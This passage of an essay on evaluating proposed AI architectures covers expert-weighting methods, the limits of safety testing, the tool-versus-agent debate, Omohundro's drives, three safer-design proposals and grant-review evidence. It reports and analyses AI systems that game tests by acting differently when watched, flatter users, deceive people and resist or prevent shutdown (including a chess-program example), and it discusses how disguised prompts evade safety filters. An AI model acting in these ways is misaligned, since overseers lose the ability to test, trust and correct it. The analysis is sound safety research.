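With *N* seed questions, the organiser then looks up 2*NG* in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. The *information score* is Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*), where *rᵢ* is the share of the whole plausible range that band *i* covers, and it is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen minimum get no weight.

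Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, giving a low, middle and high number for each. Expert A's range typically covers the middle 40% of the plausible values, with the middle number at its centre. Expert B's range typically covers only the middle 20%.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each band, from lowest to highest | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| 2*NG* | 1.5 | 6.2 |
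| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product of the scores | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 76% | 24% |

B's ranges are twice as informative, but four of the ten true values fell outside them, when only one should have. If A gives a new design a 30% chance of reaching some target and B gives it 80%, the weighted forecast is 42%, compared with 55% for a plain average. Calibration affects the weights more than information does because calibration scores can fall much further. If six true values had fallen outside B's ranges, three on each side, B's calibration score would have been 0.002 and B's weight less than 1%.

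An organiser has to test such weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with data from 33 studies, repeatedly using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. The weighted forecasts beat a plain average on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. They were somewhat less well calibrated than the average but far more informative. The test questions were similar to the ones used to set the weights, so the result doesn't show how well the weights work on the question an organiser wants answered.

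The choice of seed questions, which test experts' accuracy, is therefore critical for a new AI architecture. Questions about famous old designs are unsuitable because the experts already know how those designs turned out. Questions about next quarter's benchmark scores avoid that problem, but they test knowledge of existing systems. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so that accuracy doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

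Asking experts to forecast results from the new design itself would test their judgment more directly. A company such as AMI could train its world model at several small sizes and have an independent organiser keep the results secret. Experts would see how the smallest version performed, then forecast, for example, how many of 200 household tasks a robot would complete with a version ten times larger. This would test whether they can judge how the design's performance changes with size, which matters most in deciding whether to pay for a much larger version.

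However, the calibration score is calculated as if the ten results were independent, and results from one design are not. If the design does better than expected for a single reason, all ten true values may lie above an expert's ranges, and an otherwise good forecaster will lose almost all their weight. The organiser would do better to take one or two results from each of several unfinished designs, but rival companies would then have to share unpublished results with the organiser, including disappointing ones.

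## Claims that a design will be safe, made before it is built

A secret test on 200 household tasks would show what a robot can do, but it would be much weaker evidence that the robot is safe. Anyone watching would notice if the robot couldn't load a dishwasher, but it may pass every test and still knock over a child the first time somebody tells it to hurry in a crowded kitchen.

### Why clean test results prove so little

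One trial can show that a design is able to do a task or cause harm, but no number of harmless trials can show that it will never cause harm. A system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing something harmful each time it is used will still get through 3,000 independent trials without an incident about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). So 3,000 clean trials are reasonable evidence that the chance of harm per use is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower. If people use the system a million times a day, it could still cause up to 1,000 harmful incidents a day. To lower that limit to one a day, testers would need about three million clean trials.

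Even this assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and testing but not afterwards. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still played as skilfully as before, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

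A system that can recognise a test may behave differently when nobody is testing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

These limits are a good reason to want a design whose safety people can understand in advance. They also mean that a researcher who wrongly believes a design is safe may see only good results for years.

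### Tool or agent?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an *agent*, a system that acts in the world to achieve goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument that it could be a *tool* instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the user to drive.

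Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to a person. If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. He thought that a tool would have no reason to deceive its users, and that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He said he was not highly confident of one premise, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring actions before carrying any of them out.

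In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected that Karnofsky's sketch left the hardest parts unexplained, including how the tool would understand what the user wanted and explain its plan. A full explanation of why Deep Blue recommended a move, for example, would be a tree of billions of positions. Programmers could instead reward the tool for explanations that people accept, but then it might choose its words for their effect. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells the patient that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

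Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the normal form of software. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them.

The essayist Gwern made a stronger prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would outcompete tool AIs for two reasons.

- They are worth more money. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed.
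- They can become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source.

Gwern argued that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act. This shows that the best possible agent is at least as capable as the best possible tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. It doesn't show that the agents people build will be better or safe.

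By 2016 Karnofsky had largely changed his mind. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning (training by reward) might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also wrote that understanding how a learned system reached its conclusions looked much harder than he had assumed.

Few AI researchers had endorsed the Singularity Institute's worries, and Holden Karnofsky at first took this as a sign that they knew a strong counterargument, probably the distinction between tools and agents. When he got to know the field better, he found that most researchers had hardly considered the subject, and he saw none of them using the tool-agent distinction as an argument. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. Experts' silence about a safety claim is therefore weak evidence unless they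 have examined the claim.

In 2023 a forum post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers to judge the dispute. One reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Another argued that a robot controlled by a language model would fill a cauldron on request without flooding the room, contrary to a well-known 2017 story about how hard it is to give a machine a sensible goal. A draw was a reasonable verdict at the time, because chatbots could help with an enormous range of tasks, but mostly by answering questions.

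Agents have since become common, so Karnofsky's forecast about the default form of advanced AI was wrong, and Gwern's economic argument has held up well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used products that act with considerable independence, including agents that operate a web browser. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. People still supervise many agents closely. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

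Karnofsky was partly right that the two steps can be separated. Most agents consist of a language model and a program that lets it use tools such as a browser, so an operator can take the tools away. But the model can still give biased advice without them. Developers trained chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people approved of, which made the chatbots more likely to flatter users and endorse harmful beliefs. Yudkowsky had warned that a system that only gives advice could still do harm if its training rewarded the effect of that advice.

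### Omohundro's drives

The Singularity Institute's supporters often referred Karnofsky to an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain tendencies unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

His argument starts with a system that has a goal, even a harmless one such as winning at chess. The system will tend to improve itself, because that helps it win more games. It will then make its goal precise by turning it into a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It will protect that function, because a future version with a different goal would win fewer games. It will also gather resources and protect itself, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Suppose a chess program estimates that it will win 100 more games if it is left running,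 but that there is a 10% chance its owners will switch it off before the first one. Preventing the shutdown would gain it ten wins on average, so the program will do that if the effort means giving up fewer than ten.

Karnofsky objected that Omohundro had assumed his conclusion by defining an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. The argument therefore doesn't cover tools, despite the words "of any design".

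Armstrong and colleagues considered it nearly certain that AI systems *could* develop these drives, but found that the stronger claim, that they very probably *would*, depended on further assumptions. One is that a system would adopt a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, minus the money. A well-known theorem shows that only agents that maximise an expected score can avoid all such losses. But an agent that loses very little this way has no strong reason to change. It might also avoid adopting a precise formula because the formula could leave out something it values.

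Omohundro cited the human wish for self-improvement as support for the stronger claim. Armstrong and colleagues replied that the many people who lack this wish, or who turn down power, should then count as evidence against it. They concluded that his thesis was better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also thought it useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand in economics. The designer of a new system could then explain exactly where the system departs from the model and whether that makes it safer.

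Evidence for the weaker claim has since become much stronger. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a growing number of experiments in which language models deceived people, acted to preserve themselves or resisted being shut down. But these results don't show that Omohundro's explanation was right. A model might resist shutdown because that helps it finish a task, as he predicted, or because it learned from human writing how characters facing death behave. The experiments also mostly tested one family of designs, so they can't establish how systems of every design would behave.

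### Three proposals for a safer design

Several researchers now propose architectures that they expect to avoid such behaviour. The table separates the claims that they or others have proved or tested from those still based on intuition.

| Proposal | Proved | Tested | Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's objective-driven architecture | Nothing about the safety of the whole system | Learned world models, including simple planning with a robot arm | Designers can write guardrails that cover what matters |
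| Bengio's Scientist AI | A limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, if certain assumptions hold | No complete system | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training does not favour them |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Narrow properties of small systems | Software for modelling and checking, and some narrow controllers | People can describe the world and define harm well enough for a proof to matter |

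### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun set out his alternative to language models in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In this design, the world model predicts the result of each possible action, and a *cost module* scores the predicted situations. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σₜ *C*(*sₜ*), where *sₜ*₊₁ = *f*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

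Here *sₜ* is the situation at step *t*, *aₜ* is the action, *f* is the world model and *C* is the cost. Some costs are guardrails, such as one for moving a knife quickly near a person. LeCun argues that the system is controllable because it can only choose actions by minimising the costs its designers gave it. He wanted the built-in costs to be unchangeable so that learning could not gradually lead to bad behaviour.

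The design's safety depends on whether the world model predicts the harm and the cost module gives it enough weight. Suppose a robot can save ten units of cost by taking a short cut, with a 1% chance of hitting someone. If the designers set the cost of a collision at 500, the expected cost is only five, so the robot takes the short cut. If they set it at 5,000, the expected cost is 50, so the robot takes the long way round. A rule against any plan with more than a tiny chance of a collision would also rule out the short cut, but only if the world model estimates that chance correctly.

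The published results mainly cover the design's world models. In 2025 LeCun and his colleagues at Meta described V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it in unfamiliar laboratories could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. It planned by searching for actions whose predicted result resembled a picture of the goal. The experiments tested planning rather than safety, because nothing in the system's objective represented harm to people.

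Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that LeCun had not worked out the objectives that would make such a system treat people well. Omohundro's argument also applies more directly to this design than to a chatbot, because the design explicitly searches for ways to achieve a goal. LeCun replies that people already shape behaviour with laws, and that engineers would improve guardrails step by step, as they did with jet engines. That is plausible for household robots whose failures are visible and limited, but much less reassuring for a system that could do serious harm the first time a guardrail failed.

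### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities but not try to change anything. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the bet that it will be safe "architectural", because the bet relies on turning greater capability into better explanations rather than into more freedom to act.

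The 2026 paper describes how this would work.

1. A first program labels the training data by source. A sentence such as "I don't want to be switched off" becomes the fact that a certain character said it. The system can then learn to explain such statements without learning to imitate them.
2. The *predictor* learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given that data. Its training never depends on what happens after people use its answers. If training rewarded a predictor for forecasting elections correctly after publishing its forecasts, it could learn to publish forecasts that influenced voters.
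3. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the harm. An answer that raised this probability from 0.1% to 0.3% would raise the log-odds by 1.10, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. The same guardrail would allow an answer that raised the probability from 30% to 31%, which adds five times as much risk, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.05. The threshold therefore has to suit the situation.

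The main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a million, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000 when *C* is 100, but the theorem gives no protection when *C* is a million.

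The proof takes only a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues call the result "algebraic" once the assumption about *C* is granted. The safety claim itself is that both numbers are small, and nobody has measured either. Measuring *R* directly would be almost impossible, because a random network so rarely predicts as well as a trained one that researchers could not collect enough examples to count the dangerous ones. As with Minsky and Papert's book, readers should not trust the judgment as much as the theorem beside it.

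Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many wrong estimates that all support the same plan. If a plan could succeed only when 20 independent checks all missed the danger, and each had a 10% chance of missing it, the chance of success would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a neural network's errors are often related, and one error about a type of poison could make all 20 checks fail. The design partly addresses this by requiring training to include questions about harm, which would penalize the predictor for such an error. Nothing in the training would reward the error, though it could still arise by accident.

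Critics have also questioned the plan to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for more powerful agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a filter cannot reliably block all harmful prompts. Roughly, an attacker can disguise a request in a way that the agent has enough computing power to decode but the filter does not. If the filter is as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would need the untrusted agent. Bengio's guardrail would also check the actions an agent proposes, which may be easier to judge than a disguised prompt. But the 2026 safety case does not cover adversarial prompts, deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

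In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called their proposed system "trustworthy and safe by design". LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads research, was more careful in 2026. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, says the safety case is "not an absolute guarantee" and that the paper it describes proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The paper gives requirements for the labelling program but no finished algorithm. In July 2026, Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* described LawZero's leaders as people who hope to create a safe model.

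### Guaranteed Safe AI

The third proposal would require a proof for each system before anyone used it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Omohundro, described its three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification. The proof may set an upper limit on a probability, for example that the chance of a blackout is below one in a million a year.

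The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper" for tasks such as managing an electricity grid. The gatekeeper would allow only actions with a proof of safety. Teams in the programme have worked on mathematical languages for world models and on tools for checking them. No published gatekeeper covers a general-purpose agent acting in the open world.

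In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden units. One property was that a network would give the right kind of advice whenever another aircraft was in a certain range of positions. For that property, the proof is stronger evidence than any number of test flights, but it doesn't guarantee that the sensors measure the position correctly.

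Even a small difference between the mathematics used to verify a system and the computer's actual arithmetic can invalidate a safety guarantee. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard at MIT fooled image classifiers with pictures that verification programs had certified could not fool them. The programs had not fully accounted for how computers round numbers.

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model the human body, let alone society, precisely enough to prove that an action will do no harm. Supporters of such proofs reply that a world model can include uncertainty and assume the worst where knowledge is lacking. They would also start with limited areas such as power grids, and switch to a simple backup controller whenever events differed from the model's predictions. This answers the objection fairly well for a power grid, which engineers already know how to model, but not for a general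 assistant that can write to anyone about anything.

Proofs now look easier to produce than they did in 2024, since AI systems can write very long ones for a computer to check. But proofs don't solve the problem of defining harm, which all three proposals share. LeCun needs the definition for his guardrail costs, Dalrymple for the safety specification and Bengio for the harmful event his guardrail watches for. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their definition can be imperfect, because they don't train the predictor to find ways around it. However, an agent whose actions the guardrail checks might still find a way around the definition.

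## How funders and safety researchers can weigh a judgment about an unbuilt design

Researchers may need years to find out whether an agent could get around such a guardrail, but funders have to decide much sooner whether to pay for work on one. They may have only an expert's opinion and a small demonstration to go on. Simple arithmetic shows how much each should change their minds. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of them for AI architectures.

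### An endorsement and a test

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 designs, and 1 in 20 would meet its stated goal if built. Experts endorse 80% of the designs that would succeed and 60% of those that would fail. In a small-scale test, 70% of the designs that would succeed pass, but only 10% of those that would fail do.

| | Of 50 that would succeed | Of 950 that would fail | Chance that such a design would succeed |
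|---|---|---|---|
| Experts endorse it | 40 | 570 | 6.6% |
| Experts don't endorse it | 10 | 380 | 2.6% |
| It passes the test | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| It fails the test | 15 | 855 | 1.7% |

The experts' endorsement raises a design's chance of working only from 5% to 6.6%, because they also endorse most of the bad designs, and there are far more of those. Passing the test raises it to 27%.

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It gives the same answers more quickly:

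odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, for the endorsement and 70/10, or 7, for the test. A design starts with odds of 1 to 19, so passing the test raises its odds to 7 to 19, or a 27% chance. The next table shows how this result changes with the starting chance and the evidence. Its last row assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated to the test's.

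| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by experts who like most designs | 1.33 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 25% |
| Endorsement by an expert who backs 40% of good designs and 10% of bad ones | 4 | 3.9% | 17% | 50% |
| A pass in the test | 7 | 6.6% | 27% | 64% |
| A pass, and endorsement by experts who like most designs | 9.3 | 8.6% | 33% | 70% |

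The choosy expert in the second row misses more than half of the good designs, but an endorsement from that expert is much stronger evidence than one from someone who likes nearly everything. A funder should therefore find out what else an expert has endorsed.

A test's value depends mostly on how often bad designs pass it. If 30% of bad designs passed, a pass would raise the chance that a design works from 5% to only 11%, but if 1% passed, it would raise the chance to 79%. The General Problem Solver's success with the river puzzle was weak evidence because an unguided search could have solved it too.

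Several endorsements are stronger evidence than one only if the experts reached them independently. Five independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise the chance that the design works from 5% to 18%. If all five experts trained in the same school and share its main assumption, the chance may be close to 6.6%, the same as after a single endorsement.

An expert who gives reasons can be much more useful than these figures suggest. When a critic explains that the number of possible sequences multiplies at every step, a funder can have someone else check the argument instead of relying on the critic's record.

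### What grant reviewers can tell

NLP researchers who had to choose the better of two published ideas did no better than chance, so a ratio of 1.33 may not be too harsh on experts. Research funders have studied a similar problem on a much larger scale, because they collect expert scores for thousands of proposals and can later see what the projects they funded produced.

The best-known and most discouraging result comes from Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues, who asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no agreement among them about quality. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers never saw a really weak application, as Hamilton (2018) explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed in *When zero may not be zero* that such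 a narrow selection can easily produce an estimate of zero agreement. Across the complete range of applications to the NIH and another organisation, they found reliability above 0.6.

*Reliability* here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, as opposed to differences between reviewers and chance. In the largest study so far, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging helps, and if one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

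*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.25, three reviewers together have a reliability of 0.50, and it takes nine to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they received the most complicated applications or noticed more to argue about.

Low reliability does the most damage when a funder can choose only a few proposals. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) counts a choice as wrong if an unlimited number of similar reviewers would not have put the proposal in the top group. It estimates that if two reviewers score each proposal and the funder takes the top 5%, about three quarters of the choices may be wrong. If more than four fairly consistent reviewers score each one and the funder takes the top half, the figure is 18%. Even an unlimited number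 of reviewers could be wrong about whether a design would work, so the real error rate may be higher.

Reviewers agree more often about poor applications than about good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the weaker applications but for only 33–35% of the best ones. This is partly because two reviewers can differ a lot about a weak application and still both place it below the funding cutoff.

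Reviewers also agree relatively well about the applicant. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals*, estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.3 for the investigator, compared with 0.2 for the proposal's overall impact. The researchers suggest that reviewers may simply be counting past grants and publications. Doing so would produce consistent scores, but Hinton's record was a poor guide to how well capsules would work.

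In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported that review scores predicted the results of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had about 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications, even after allowing for the applicant's record. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall then re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, the range in which the NIH now makes its choices. Within that range, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time.

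The two findings are compatible, because a weak tendency can show up clearly in a very large sample and still be of little help with a single decision. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 54% figure means that landing in the better-scored half has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, below even the 1.33 in the example. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* that the scores did pick out the best-rated 2%, although established researchers may attract both high scores and citations whatever they propose.

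Citations are a rough measure of success, and biomedical grants differ from AI architectures in many ways. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) also warn in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that funded applications cover a narrow range of scores, which hides some of the reviewers' skill. It seems reasonable to trust experts to throw out badly flawed proposals, but to give little weight to their ranking of the rest. Fang and colleagues suggest choosing among the best 20% at random. A lottery would suit a programme of small grants for new architectures, but funders ought to hold off on a billion-dollar investment until they have better evidence than a proposal.

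### Paying in stages

A funder can get that evidence by paying for a small test first. Suppose 100 designs have the same 5% success rate, and each costs $2 million to test and $100 million to build in full.

| Policy | Designs built | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build them all | 100 | $10 billion | 5 | $2 billion |
| Build those that experts endorse | 61 | $6.1 billion | 4 | $1.5 billion |
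| Test them all and build those that pass | 13 | $1.5 billion | 3.5 | $430 million |
| Test only those that experts endorse and build those that pass | 8.5 | $970 million | 2.8 | $350 million |

Testing cuts the cost per success by almost four fifths but loses 1.5 of the five good designs. In practice, a funder can add more stages, each with a bigger test.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government, works somewhat like this. Its staff can shrink, extend or end a running project. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal records to show that staff often used these powers, especially to change timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to good. Projects whose time or money they cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects originally planned at about the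 size the cut projects ended up. This suggests that staff could recognise many of the weaker projects once work was under way, although the cuts themselves may have disrupted some of them.

ARPA-E also gives its program directors unusual freedom to ignore reviewers. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines 165 completed projects, about half of which scored too low to have been chosen by average review score. These projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. But the sample was small, and for publications the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points worse than the high-scoring projects to 9 points better. Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe what the rejected high scorers would have achieved.

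Among low-scoring proposals, the directors tended to fund those that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another disliked them. They also tried to cover several technical approaches in each program, which a reviewer who sees only a few proposals cannot do.

The power to stop a project helps only if funders use it. MITI could have changed course in any year of the Fifth Generation project, but ICOT kept building special machines. Funders can also stop too readily. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) distinguishes between improving a known technology, where strict rules for ending failed projects work well, and searching for a new one, where funders need patience and must expect early failures. Widrow's group at Stanford would have missed every milestone for training two layers of a neural network, because nobody there had thought of back-propagation. A failed test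 should therefore stop the next, larger payment, but it need not end all the research.

### When caution costs too much

The last two rows of the table on staged funding also give a reason not to rely on experts to decide which designs to test. Testing every design costs about $530 million more than testing only the endorsed ones and yields 0.7 more successes, or about $750 million per extra success. The funder should also test designs that the experts reject if a success is worth more than that, and a successful AI architecture could easily be worth many times as much.

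Neural networks are the obvious historical example of a design that succeeded after experts had dismissed it. A funder who followed the consensus would have given them nothing for much of the 1970s and again in the 1990s. Goldstein and Kearney mention a similar defence of the US military's research agency, whose supporters say that the internet and satellite navigation made up for its failures. But people choose such examples already knowing which projects succeeded, and most of the rejected designs that really were hopeless have been forgotten. The examples show that a consensus can be badly wrong, but not that a design is more likely to work because experts reject it.

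Diversity matters because a funder usually needs only one design to work. If a funder backs 20 independent designs, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If all 20 instead rest on a single premise with a 10% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of working if it is true, each design still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works falls to about 10%. With ten independent premises and two designs for each, it is 54%.

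The funder doesn't need to know which expert is right to do any of this. A funder who was sure that Lenat, Goertzel or LeCun had found the right path would put everything into it, but one who thinks each has a small chance of being right should pay for a decisive test of each. That funder should also prefer a tenth proposal based on a new premise to one that shares the premise of the other nine. The money can't be spread too thinly, because a grant too small to pay for an informative test buys almost nothing.

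### Safety decisions

A mistake about a design's capability usually means a wasted grant or a missed opportunity. When the claim is about safety, one kind of mistake can be far worse than the other. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a new design is safe. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Decision | Result if the design is safe | Result if it is dangerous | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
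| Study a small version in isolation | +5 | −10 | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = +3.5 |
| Deploy it widely | +100 | −5,000 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 5,000 = −410 |

The same 90% confidence that a design is safe justifies researching it but not deploying it. Research is worthwhile unless the chance of danger exceeds one in three, while deployment makes sense only if that chance is below about 2%. If the possible loss were a trillion dollars, the chance of danger would have to be below 0.01% to justify deployment, and no intuition about an unbuilt system can support that much confidence.

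Research is also still worth doing if experts are quite overconfident. If designs that experts call 90% safe turn out to be safe only 70% of the time, the research still has an expected gain of 0.5, while the expected loss from deployment grows to 1,430. But the research figures assume that the isolation works and that publishing the results wouldn't mainly help somebody else build the dangerous version at full size.

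Passing a test can lower the estimated chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 2%, provided that dangerous systems usually fail the test. If safe systems pass 95% of the time, dangerous ones must pass no more than about 17% of the time. A dangerous system that recognises the test and behaves well might pass 80% of the time, in which case a pass would lower the chance of danger only to 8.6%.

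Supporters of a safer architecture may argue that companies will otherwise deploy a more dangerous one. If that design has a 20% chance of causing the same disaster, switching to the 10% design halves the expected loss. This is a good reason to speed up research on the safer design, but it justifies deployment only if nobody can persuade or require the companies to wait. The people who stand to profit from deployment are poorly placed to judge that, because they would receive much of the 100 while other people bore most of the 5,000.

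Safety researchers also have to decide which designs to study, and they can go wrong by ignoring a design because experts doubt it will work. Suppose a design has a 5% chance of working, preparing for its dangers costs $1 million, and being unprepared would cost $100 million if it worked. The expected loss from doing nothing is $5 million, so the preparation is worth paying for even though the experts are probably right. A safety researcher who ignored language models because most experts doubted them would have made this mistake.

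### Questions for a proposer

A funder can learn a lot about a design-stage claim before paying for anything by asking the person who makes it a few questions.

- What will the system do, by what date and with how much money, and how likely is that? Goertzel published dates and budgets, but without probabilities nobody can tell a confident forecast from a hopeful one.
- What result would show that the design is wrong? The answer should concern what the system can do, unlike Lenat's stopping rule for Cyc.
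- What is the smallest test that the design would probably fail if the claim were false? For a new kind of neural network, this might be a comparison of scaling laws with an equally well-tuned Transformer.
- Which premises has somebody proved, which have they tested and which do they merely believe? The theorem about Scientist AI, for example, depends on two unmeasured numbers.
- Who has tried to find a flaw, and how good are those people at judging such things? If they have answered test questions, the funder can give the better forecasters more weight, as Cooke's method does.

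Someone with a really new idea may not be able to answer all of these questions. Rosenblatt, for example, could not have said in 1958 how to train a second layer. A funder can give a small first grant to find the missing answers, then use them to decide the size of the next grant.
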